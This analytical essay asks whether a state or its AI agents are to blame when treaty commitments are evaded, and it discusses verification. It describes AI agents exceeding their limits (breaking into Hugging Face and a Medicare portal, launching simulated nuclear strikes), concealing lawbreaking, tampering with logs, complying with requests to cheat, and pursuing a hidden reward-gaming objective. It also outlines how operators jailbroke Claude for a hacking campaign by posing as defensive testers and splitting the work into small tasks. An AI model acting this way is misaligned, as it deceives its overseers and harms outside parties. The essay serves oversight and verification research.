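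Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from gathering information to breaking in. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, agents chose a victim that nobody had given them.

The campaign suggests that a state-linked group can hand most of a hostile operation to AI while keeping the main decisions for itself. It isn't evidence that states use AI to evade treaties. Anthropic doesn't mention any treaty that the campaign broke or got around, and states have spied on each other for centuries.

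It also gives some support to the worry about obedience. Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made things up, such as claiming to have login details that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent that reported honestly to whoever was in charge would have served the operators better.

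### Why states keep agreements anyway

Governments often aren't looking for a way out of their commitments, though the argument so far assumes they always are. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that a state that breaks a treaty risks its reputation and may provoke the other side to stop complying too. SALT I let either party withdraw instead, with six months' notice, if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

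The State Department's report to the Senate describes several disputes that ended well. The United States suspected that the Soviets had tested an air-defence radar as part of a system to shoot down ballistic missiles. A separate treaty prohibited such tests. The United States raised the matter, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. In 1976 the Soviets admitted, before the Americans had asked, that they had not finished dismantling 41 old launchers on time. They agreed to start no more sea trials of submarines with replacement launchers until they had finished the dismantling.

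Some of the complaints were about the United States. From 1973 its crews put shelters of about 2,700 square feet over missile silos during construction, to keep out the weather. The Soviets objected that the shelters hid the silos. The Americans denied trying to hide them, but cut the shelters to almost half the size and stopped using them in 1979. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner at the time, told the senators that the two sides' complaints took up roughly equal amounts of the commission's time.

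The State Department had reason to present this record favourably, because the administration was asking the Senate to approve SALT II. But even if we accept the record in full, it mostly shows that the parties could settle suspected violations. They couldn't settle the dispute over multiple warheads in the same way, because neither side had broken a rule. States can have a good compliance record and still get much of the advantage that an agreement was supposed to limit.

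### Why AI could make cheating cheaper

Needing people to do its cheating helps keep a government honest. If X ordered a human team to break into Y's grid, some members might refuse on moral grounds and others might talk to a journalist. They might fear arrest or frozen assets if they travelled abroad, or prosecution at home after a change of government. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that these concerns would do little or nothing to restrain loyal-but-lawless agents, which serve their principal's interests and will break rules to do so. Such agents may also be better than people at hiding what they have done and for whom.

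A variation on the earlier example shows how replacing people with agents that never talk could lead X to cheat. Suppose intrusion is still worth 10 to X, but the treaty also bans the supplier route, so X's best permitted option is public data, worth 4. The penalty for exposure is 20. A human team has a 40% chance of exposure, and half of that comes from the risk that someone will talk. The expected penalty is 8, so intrusion is worth only 2, less than public data, and X keeps its promise. If agents that never talk replace the team, under the same treaty and with the same inspectors from Y, the chance of exposure drops to 20% and the expected penalty to 4. Intrusion is then worth 6, and X cheats.

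Permitted channels also depend on secrecy. A banker who helped X buy up the supplier's debt could tell Y what the purchase was for, and Y could then block it. An AI agent doing the same work would be less likely to warn anyone.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Treaty-Following AI* cites studies in which people who delegated tasks to AI behaved more dishonestly, often because they could encourage the AI to cheat without explicitly telling it to. The AI agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. These studies are about individuals, however, and the findings may not apply to governments, which have lawyers, rivals and records that individuals don't.

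AI wouldn't remove every witness either. Someone has to give the orders, and that person can still leak them or go to prison for them. The AI agents may leak information too, since *Treaty-Following AI* refers to tests in which leading models leaked sensitive information when faced with replacement or a change in their goals. In the 2025 campaign, the company that provided the AI noticed the operation, closed the accounts and published a report on it. A state could avoid being noticed by an outside company if it ran its own model on its own computers, so AI probably reduces the number of witnesses most for the few states that can build good models themselves.

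### Agents that refuse

Developers train many AI agents to refuse harmful requests, so the assumption that these agents have no conscience is too simple. The operators of GTG-1002 couldn't just order Claude to attack, so they told it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm and split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude's training made the operation more awkward but didn't prevent it, because a model can refuse only requests it recognises as harmful.

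States might go further and agree to build agents that refuse to break treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2024 that this was probably feasible for the systems of the time, with a few years of substantial effort, but that it might be extremely difficult for future ones. Such agents would considerably weaken the case against the state if Y could be sure that X used no others. But X controls the training and could keep a second set of agents without the restriction.

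Refusal also works better against violation than against evasion. Buying the supplier's debt doesn't breach X's promise, so an agent that refuses only breaches would do it. *Treaty-Following AI* expresses the hope that its agents would help states respect a treaty's intent as well as its letter, and O'Keefe's rule about ambiguity has a similar aim. Both need some shared understanding of what the parties intended. If the Soviet Union had designed missiles in 1973 with such an agent, bound to follow the Interim Agreement, the agent would have had little reason to refuse to work on the SS-19. The definition of "heavy" that would have ruled out the missile appeared only in an American statement, which the Soviet Union had rejected.

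## The case that the two cannot be separated

Suppose one of the AI agents that manage X's foreign investments buys up the debt of the company that supplies Y's power grid. The purchase makes no money, but the agent has worked out that X would be better off with a hold over Y. The agent is serving X's interests, so it isn't misaligned in the usual sense, but no official told it to buy the debt.

The case therefore falls between the two kinds of evasion. X didn't order the purchase, but its ministers may be delighted by it.

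*Treaty-Following AI* makes the best case that such behaviour is a separate threat. It lists loyal-but-lawless agents separately from hijacked and misaligned ones, and argues that they could break a treaty, without being told to, whenever they judged that this would benefit their state. The paper is mainly about violations, but its argument applies at least as well to evasion. If an agent can come up with a purchase on its own and its state benefits from it, it may make little sense to ask whether the AI or the state is the main threat.

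### How a loyal agent comes to evade

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls these agents "AI henchmen". Such an agent cares about the law only because of the consequences of breaking it, but it can still be cautious. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit because getting caught with the drugs would hurt him far more than a faster trip would help.

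An agent that reasons like this will tend to choose permitted channels, such as the supplier's debt, because they carry less risk of punishment.

It is harder to say whether X wanted the purchase. In the earlier example, leverage over the supplier was worth 9 to X and public data was worth 4. Let g be the value that X's government places on honouring the purpose of its promise as well as the wording. The supplier route is then worth 9 − g, so X prefers public data if g is more than 5. An agent that counts only X's material gain ignores g and buys the debt either way. The ministers would have ordered this if g is 2 but forbidden it if g is 7. In the second case the agent is misaligned, because it ignores part of what X cares about.

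Governments don't rate their own good faith numerically, and two ministers in the same cabinet might give very different ratings. There may be no clear answer to whether X wanted the purchase, even for someone who could read every minister's mind.

A loyal agent might also hide its actions from its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that henchmen could conceal their lawbreaking so that the people they serve can plausibly deny knowing about it. They compare this to middle managers who break the law to meet their bosses' targets and don't tell the bosses, to protect them from liability. X's ministers could then truthfully tell Y that they knew nothing, but only because their agent had decided they were better off not knowing.

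### From order to ignorance

Cyber security experts have dealt with a similar problem for years, because governments may conduct, support, encourage or ignore attacks by hackers. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) proposed a spectrum of state responsibility for such attacks and argued that knowing who is to blame may be more useful to policymakers than knowing who carried out the attack.

We can similarly order the cases involving X's agents by how much X contributed. In each case, an agent ends up buying the supplier's debt.

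| X's contribution | What happened beforehand |
|---|---|
| Explicit order | A minister told the agent to buy the debt |
| Hint | A minister remarked to the agent that it would be no bad thing if Y's grid company needed X's goodwill |
| Goal with no limits | A minister told the agent to get X as much leverage over Y as the treaty allows |
| Known tendency left uncorrected | The ministry asked only for good investments, but knew that its agents tended to buy up Y's suppliers |
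| Sincere ignorance | The ministry asked only for good investments and had no idea that its agents did this |

When the order is explicit, X did it, and the agent only supplied the labour. The same is true of the hint. The minister could later claim to have been making conversation, but the remark led to the purchase only because the agent correctly understood what the minister wanted.

When the minister sets a goal with no limits, X has chosen the result and left the means to the agent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI given the world's financial data and laws and a similar instruction, to seek "maximum profit legally", will find many new hacks, some so far beyond human comprehension that nobody will notice them. If X's minister could have guessed that the agent would go after suppliers, it is fair to say that X evaded the commitment. If the agent found a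 channel that no official could have imagined, X caused the evasion and benefited from it, but didn't choose it.

A known tendency is different because X's part in it grows over time. The first purchase was the agent's idea. If the ministry finds out and leaves the agent running, it chooses to allow the next purchase, and by the fifth, allowing the purchase is little different from ordering it. X may even be more to blame in this case than if a minister had set an unlimited goal without thinking about how the agent would reach it.

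In the case of sincere ignorance, X did not do the evading. X deployed the agent and paid for its computers, and lawyers may hold it responsible for that, but nobody in its government chose the evasion. So "the state did it" stops being true somewhere between the case of the unlimited goal and the case of sincere ignorance. The exact point depends more on what X's officials foresaw and knew than on what they told the agent.

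### Experiments on delegation and cheating

The evidence that people cheat more when they delegate to AI also shows how they behave in the middle of this scale. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 such experiments. In the main task, participants saw a die roll in private, reported the number, and earned as many cents as the number they reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60.

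The first study had 597 participants, in four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a machine do it:

- The rule group told the machine exactly which number to report for each possible roll.
- The training group chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. The reports were honest in one set, sometimes too high in another, and always 6 in the third.
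- The goal group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", with five notches in between.

About 95% of the people who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75% in the rule group, 50% in the training group and 15% in the goal group. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, found almost the same pattern among those who used it.

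Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's wish to think of themselves as honest. That is difficult for someone who has just written "if the roll is 1, report 6", but easier for someone who turns a dial towards profit and never has to spell out the lie. Some participants may not have thought of turning the dial as cheating. A minister who asks for as much leverage as the treaty allows might likewise see nothing improper in the request.

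Köbis and colleagues also tested how agents respond to requests in ordinary language. They asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human and a machine, and recruited 975 others to act as the human agents, who had a financial incentive to comply. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, though some only hinted at it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

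In the die task, people didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines complied much more often. Köbis and colleagues also ran a tax task, in which participants could under-report their earnings to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed about 25–40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible. Machines obeyed about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may behave differently.

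In a further study, participants gave no instructions and chose an agent after seeing how each had reported past rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This resembles the case of the known tendency. X's ministry could get the evasion it wanted by picking the agents with the best results and never asking how they got them. Similarly, O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for henchmen because every legal constraint built into an agent hinders its principal's goals.

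### What carries over to governments

The finding about obedient machines probably carries over best to governments, because a model that cheats for a member of the public has no obvious reason to refuse a civil servant. The finding about vague goals plausibly applies too, because ministers normally set objectives and leave the details to others, and a vague instruction is easier to defend at an inquiry.

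Governments also have experience of distancing themselves from wrongdoing. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how states can obscure their part in cyberattacks by leaving the operations to non-state agents. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. But in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine AI agents at a tax authority that pick the government's opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision to do so.

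The finding about honesty is harder to apply. The participants could gain only a few cents by cheating, and their main reason not to was to keep a good opinion of themselves. An official who evades a treaty for the sake of the country may feel proud of it. Such an official doesn't need a vague goal to ease their conscience, and there is no reason to think that 95% of officials would behave honestly if they had to do the work themselves.

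Misreporting a die roll is also a lie, which makes it more like violating a commitment than evading one. Many human agents refused to lie, but a human banker would probably buy the supplier's debt without objecting. The gap between human and machine obedience should therefore be smaller for evasion than for violation. Finally, the participants worked alone, but a government's instructions usually pass through several people. One of them might object, or each might assume that someone else had checked.

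### Whether it would stop if the state wanted it to

People who think the two threats are separate can reply that there are clear cases of each, even though some cases are mixed. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI didn't want, is easy to distinguish from the spying campaign that Anthropic uncovered, in which people picked the targets.

Many of the harder cases can also be sorted out by asking whether the behaviour would stop if the state sincerely wanted it to. If so, the state is the source of the problem; otherwise, the AI is.

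In the delegation experiments, both human and machine agents overwhelmingly gave honest reports when their principals asked for them. The principals could have stopped the cheating just by asking for honesty, so by this test the cheating came from them, even though a machine submitted the false numbers. The test gives the same answer for an order or a hint, because an obedient agent would leave the supplier alone if X's minister told it to.

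It also gives a clear answer for the misaligned agents of July 2026, which OpenAI tried and failed to keep off the internet. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) offers a reason why wanting a behaviour to stop may not be enough: nobody can reduce a trained system's behaviour to fixed rules, so engineers can't just delete the faulty one.

For a loyal-but-lawless agent, the answer may depend on how clearly the state expresses itself. Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings to the requests for full cheating. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best, though even that usually didn't eliminate the cheating. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity was less effective. These warnings contradicted what the principal had asked for, so a state that had really changed its mind should find it easier to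 be obeyed. Still, a general order to respect the treaty might not change much. A ban on buying up Y's suppliers might work, but X can issue it only if someone in its government has thought of that tactic.

We also have to decide what counts as stopping the evasion. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that a state can cut off an AI agent in the middle of a task, because it controls the computers the agent runs on. With human agents, it mostly has to rely on the threat of punishment afterwards. But if switching the agent off counts, X can stop anything its agents do, so X is always to blame under the test. A better test is whether X could stop the evasion and still have the agent do its job. Even then, the fix might take six months of retraining, and a government that won't pay for that has only a weak desire to stop the evasion.

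The test also assumes that X has a single will. X's foreign ministry, which negotiated the treaty, might sincerely want the agents to leave the supplier alone, while the intelligence agency that runs them is happy with the results. The evasion would stop if the agency wanted it to, but the ministry's wishes might make no difference.

The test fails most seriously when a state has chosen not to find out. Suppose X's agents keep complete logs, and a minister has told the staff not to read them. If someone told her about the supplier, she would have to ban the purchases, and the agents would obey. The same is true of an honest minister who had no way of knowing. In both cases the behaviour would stop if the minister wanted it to, so the test can't distinguish deliberate ignorance from honest ignorance.

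One way to repair it is to ask first whether X would have found out if it had sincerely wanted to know. This can often be answered in practice. If one agent in a hundred was buying up Y's suppliers, and the logs were accurate, reading 300 logs at random would give X about a 95% chance of catching at least one such agent. A ministry that won't do even that has probably decided it would rather not know. If only one agent in ten thousand was doing it, X would need to read about 30,000 logs for the same chance, and a ministry that missed it might just have been unlucky.

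## Whether an outsider can tell which one happened

X's ministers can read their own agents' logs, but Y has to judge from outside. Suppose Y's government learns that one of X's agents has bought the grid supplier's debt. If a minister ordered the purchase, Y should expect more like it and might bar X's investors from its infrastructure. If the agent acted alone, a ban would punish a government that may be just as unhappy about the purchase and might have reversed it after a phone call.

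An inquiry is harder to start after evasion than after a violation. If X's agents had broken into the grid, Y could open a criminal investigation and demand an explanation. Buying debt breaks neither the law nor X's promise, so X can call it an ordinary investment and doesn't have to explain who decided to make it.

### Benefit and motive

Y can easily see that X benefits, because X now has a hold over the grid. This benefit is evidence that X gave an order only if agents acting alone are less likely to help X than agents under orders. That is true of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which didn't benefit their developer, but not of a loyal-but-lawless agent, which pursues X's advantage without an order.

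A third state could also frame X by hijacking one of X's agents and using it to pursue something X was known to want. X can hide a benefit by not using it. For example, leverage over a supplier is most useful in a crisis, so years might pass before anyone outside X's government saw what the purchase was for.

Y can also compare the purchase with what X has wanted in the past. If X's military has written about putting pressure on foreign power grids, and X's human investors have already tried to buy the same company, X seems more likely to have ordered the purchase. The technology companies and government agencies targeted in the 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic uncovered are the sort an intelligence service would choose. An odd target suggests that the agent had some task of its own. But X can cheaply make a target look odd by having its agent also buy the debt of nine companies with no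 strategic value, so that the supplier looks like one item in a badly chosen portfolio.

### Instructions and logs

The agent's instructions, its written reasoning and the log of its actions would come closest to showing whether the evasion came from the AI or its state. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published advice on what to keep after an AI incident. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, they want developers to keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did and how it reasoned, along with records of actions the system rejected.

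X would hold nearly all of this evidence about its own agents. It could delete the order or forge logs that omit it. A minister could also give the order aloud to an official, who would then type something harmless. Y can't infer much if X refuses to show its logs, because X might refuse even if it were innocent, to avoid revealing what else its agents were doing.

The agent may have tampered with the records too, as some agents did in July. The US agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check them with AI models from a different family. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on a model that had taken part in it.

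Y would have some records of its own. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises organisations to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on logs from the system the agent entered. Neither the agent nor its state writes those logs. They can show what the agent did and when, but not who told it to.

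### Running the system again

If X has kept a copy of the agent, investigators could put the copy in the same situation without any suspicious instruction and see whether it buys the debt again. The US advice covers most of what they would need. It recommends that developers preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), earlier saved versions of the model, and the environment it was working in. It also suggests replaying an incident, but for the narrower purpose of checking that improved safeguards would have caught it.

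One rerun isn't enough, because agents don't behave the same way every time. In the British exercise, the behaviour appeared in about one run in five with Mythos 5 and one in 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, 20 reruns would have a 99% chance of showing it at least once with Mythos 5, but only a 44% chance with Sol. Investigators would therefore learn very little from seeing nothing in 20 reruns of a model like Sol.

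If the copy buys the debt, that shows only that the agent could have acted without an order. X might still have ordered the purchase. X might also hand over a different model, or retrain the copy after the event so that it buys suppliers' debt without an order. X may well refuse to hand over anything, since the weights of a government's best agents would be among its most valuable secrets.

### Disclosure and what the state stops

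If a government tells Y about the purchase before Y finds out, that is some evidence that the government didn't order it. A government that didn't want the purchase has a reason to disclose it early, while one that ordered it in secret usually has a reason to keep quiet.

X can fake this as well. If it learns that Y's investigators are getting close, it can confess first and blame the agent. It can also sacrifice one operation to protect the rest, by admitting to the debt purchase while its agents keep buying shares in two other suppliers. But an honest government may stay silent because it doesn't know what its agent did.

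What X does next may be more informative, because it can require X to give something up. The US advice is to shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, cancel the login credentials they obtained, and check that containment works before restarting. In the debt case, X could also sell the debt, giving up the leverage that made an order plausible. Y could watch the sale, though it would need to check that the buyer wasn't a front for X. Y couldn't easily check that X had paused similar agents, because X might announce a pause and keep them running on another network.

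### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule gives Y a way to combine these clues. Y starts with odds that X directed the purchase, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if directed) / P(evidence if uninstructed)

Suppose that Y starts with odds of 3 to 7, a 30% chance that X directed the purchase. The numbers here are only illustrative.

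| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of directed to uninstructed | Chance that X directed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| The purchase benefits X | 3 | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| X denies ordering it | 1 | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| X disclosed it before Y detected it | 1/5 | 1.8 to 7 | about 20% |

X's denial isn't evidence either way, because X would deny giving the order whether or not it had. Disclosing the evasion before Y detects it more than cancels out the benefit to X, because Y ends up less suspicious than it was at the start.

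The result depends heavily on Y's starting odds. If a more suspicious official in Y began with odds of 7 to 3 that X gave the order, the same evidence would lower them to 4.2 to 3, a 58% chance. The two officials would probably still recommend different responses, despite using the same facts and arithmetic.

Y also has to avoid counting a fact twice. States mostly aim at things that benefit them, so if Y has already multiplied the odds by 3 because the purchase benefits X, the fact that it fits X's known aims adds little. Multiplying by 3 again would overstate the odds at 27 to 7, or 79%.

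The ratios change if X knows how Y reasons. If Y goes easier on states that disclose early, more of the guilty ones will do so. If a guilty state becomes half as likely as an innocent one to disclose early, rather than one-fifth as likely, disclosure lowers the odds of an order only from 9:7 to 4.5:7, which is still a 39% chance. If guilty states disclosed early as often as innocent ones, early disclosure would be no better evidence of innocence than a denial.

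Silence is also evidence, but its strength depends on how well an innocent X monitors its agents. If an innocent X would disclose first half the time and a guilty X a tenth of the time, silence is 1.8 times as likely from a guilty X (90% against 50%). Silence then raises the chance of an order from 56% to 70%. If X's monitoring is poor, and the disclosure rates are instead 10% and 2%, a guilty X is still one-fifth as likely to disclose as an innocent one. But silence then raises the chance of an order only from 56% to 58%, because X would probably stay silent either way.

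The example also leaves out hijacking. If Y starts with relative weights of 3 for an order, 6 for an agent acting alone and 1 for an outsider framing X, the benefit to X triples the weights of both the order and the frame-up. The weights become 9, 6 and 3, which puts the chance of an order at 50% and the chance of a frame-up at 17%. The benefit to X can't distinguish an order from a frame-up, because anyone framing X would make sure that X appeared to benefit.

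### The American definition of a control incident

Advice from NIST, the NSA and CISA defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, or the operator's means of overseeing them. Whether an event qualifies therefore depends on whether anyone ordered the actions. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent executive order tells US agencies to use for AI, according to ExecutiveGov. The advice is voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train or test agents.

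The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An agent can compromise explicit or implicit limits, so the definition could cover the agents at Britain's AI Security Institute even though they broke no written instruction. The definition also extends beyond hacking. The National Law Review's summary includes unauthorised financial transactions among its examples, so an agent that bought the supplier's debt against its operator's evident wishes could cause a control incident without breaching any treaty.

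An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat an action as instructed if an attacker caused it by planting text for the agent to read, or if someone built a backdoor (a hidden trigger) into the model to cause it. This makes sense for engineers, because the fix depends on whether the agent went wrong by itself or an attacker took it over.

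The definition is less useful to Y, because "instructed" covers both an order from X's minister and a hijacking by a criminal gang. If investigators ruled out a control incident, Y still wouldn't know whether X was to blame. The definition is also unclear about cases between an order and sincere ignorance. For example, an agent told to get as much leverage as the treaty allows hasn't obviously gone beyond its instructions when it buys the supplier's debt. X could keep its agents' actions from counting as control incidents by giving the agents very broad instructions.

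Another objection is that people often have to respond to an action before they know the intent behind it. An action prompted by planted text may look like the agent's own idea until someone finds the text, and OpenAI took days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Investigators might need weeks with the logs to conclude that an action was uninstructed, but a government deciding whether to warn a rival may have only hours. It would be better to base an urgent warning on a condition that both sides can observe, such as an agent entering a system without permission, and investigate the cause later.

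TechRadar's article makes a similar complaint on behalf of victims. To them, an agent's break-in is an intrusion whoever caused it, and the article advises them to report it as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Existing rules would probably cover a hijacked agent in the same way, so the exclusion matters more for deciding who was responsible than for reporting.

### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how disclosure can work when nobody intended harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

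Channel 4 News reports that OpenAI didn't discover the breach until August and told the Australian government in September. TechRadar puts the notice 84 days after the breach, so the breach can't have happened before 9 June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain. Altman admitted that the agents "took actions we did not intend".

In the Bayesian example, this would count as disclosure before detection, because Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI. The disclosure was also very slow. If Australian officials had noticed the intrusion in July and asked OpenAI, the company might well have sincerely denied it, then confessed weeks later. Between rivals, that could look like a failed cover story.

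Other companies have been about as slow. According to TechRadar, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. So two or three months of silence from X would be weak evidence of an order, at least until developers get better at noticing what their agents do.

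Delay can also destroy evidence. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the same article. If the Medicare service did the same, Australia heard about the breach six days before the logs of it would have expired. The arithmetic is right, though the article's author works for a security company, which may have an interest in persuading customers to keep more logs.

The case is better evidence of how fast a developer discloses than of whether an outsider can believe the disclosure, because Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect that Washington wanted its health statistics. The news broke in September, on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Cory Alpert wrote in *US v China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the case raised for the first time the prospect of hostile acts by AI "without a political decision behind them". The attack on Hugging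 Face had arguably raised that prospect already, but this time the target was a government.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

At the end of Xi's visit, the United States and China agreed to set up a way to tell each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. On 25 September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese statement gives the date as November.

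The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese statement called it AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't say what counts as an incident.

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, told Channel 4 News that if an American agent hacks a Chinese website, or the reverse, the channel has to let each government convince the other that "it's our AI agents autonomously doing this hacking" and not a deliberate attack on its infrastructure. She fears that small incidents could otherwise escalate into an international crisis. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thinks the danger is greater when the two countries trust each other less, because people wouldn't know whether a model had gone wrong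 or someone had acted deliberately.

A phone line isn't enough to convince anyone. If X calls only to say that its agent acted alone, that is a denial, which changes nothing in the Bayesian example. The channel would help most if X used it to report an act that Y hadn't yet noticed, and sent details that Y could check against its own logs. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called an AI hotline a step in the right direction. But he added, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

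The threshold for a call is still undecided. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's condition but probably not Chan's. The debt purchase might meet neither condition, because the agent wouldn't have entered any system without permission or done any immediate harm.

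Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction is sensible for planning, but a government receiving a call about an incident may be unable to tell which kind it is. Sisson also thinks the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Triolo pointed out that each government would first need its own rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. The US practices published in October only ask companies to share AI-specific details voluntarily. He also suggested dedicated technical staff for the channel and thought its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. But the details that would make a report believable, such as logs and copies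 of the agent, are often the ones a state most wants to protect.

EconoTimes reported that by 17 November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken about the plan in New York a week earlier. He expected the November talks to cover tests of advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command.

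Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, but doesn't mention the incident channel or the dialogue. The White House had not released its own account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

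Bessent's announcement the next day, reported in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, was about the military understanding and doesn't settle how either country would report an agent that acted without orders. It is also unclear whether the presidents' conversation was the exchange promised for November or officials still have to hold one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

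## What verification must examine in each case

Once Y learns of the debt purchase, its investigators have a particular act to explain. Treaty inspectors, however, work for years before anything goes wrong, so they have to decide in advance what to examine. If Y mainly fears that X's agents will evade the commitment by themselves, its inspectors should examine the agents' dispositions, meaning how they tend to act in new situations. X's government may want to know this as much as Y does.

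If Y's main fear is X's government, the same examination could find nothing wrong. An obedient agent that leaves Y's suppliers alone until a minister tells it otherwise will pass every test run before that order. Inspectors would need to find out which models X runs, where it runs them and on what orders, while X tried to mislead them.

### Testing what an agent tends to do

The simplest check is a behavioural test, in which inspectors put an agent in an invented situation and record what it does. For X's forecasting agent, they could simulate Y's electricity market, set an accuracy target that the agent can't meet with public data, and leave the supplier's maintenance records accessible. Over several hundred runs, they would count how often the agent tried to get the records and how often it asked a human first.

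Fujimoto and Benz describe a test of this kind on military decisions, in which Xu and colleagues (2025) placed 12 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, in simulated settings. The models took catastrophic actions and used deception without any instruction to do so, and disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Stronger reasoning didn't reduce the risk. Those models are old now, and a model that launches missiles in a simulation might not do so in a real command centre. But both parties to the 2024 nuclear statement would probably want to see such results before giving AI a larger part in nuclear command.

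Testing for evasion is harder than testing for violation, because the treaty doesn't define what counts as failing. An agent that breaks into the grid has clearly failed, but one that asks the supplier for its records hasn't violated the treaty, so X and Y would first have to agree that asking counts against it. If they could agree on every such channel, they could have listed them all in the treaty. It might be easier to test only whether the agent asks a human before going ahead with a doubtful plan.

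A government that intends to keep its commitments has good reason to help with these tests, and may already have run them. But it also has reason to limit what it shares, because Y could use results showing which situations make X's agents misbehave to induce that misbehavior. X may also be less willing to expose an agent that is loyal to it but willing to break the law than one that ignores its interests.

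### Looking for a hidden objective

Behavioural tests cover only the situations that inspectors think of. An audit for hidden objectives tries to find the aim behind the behaviour, which would help predict what the agent will do in other situations. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Anthropic tried this. Researchers trained a model with the secret aim of doing whatever it believed the automated scorers used in training would rate highly, including things they rated highly by mistake. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model.

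Three teams found it. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data and looking for recognisable concepts inside the network. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and failed to find it.

Y's inspectors would start in the position of the fourth team. To do as well as the others, they would need X's weights and training data, which X guards closely. Their task might also be harder, because an agent that goes wrong by accident may have several aims that nobody planned, while the researchers had deliberately given the model one aim they could describe.

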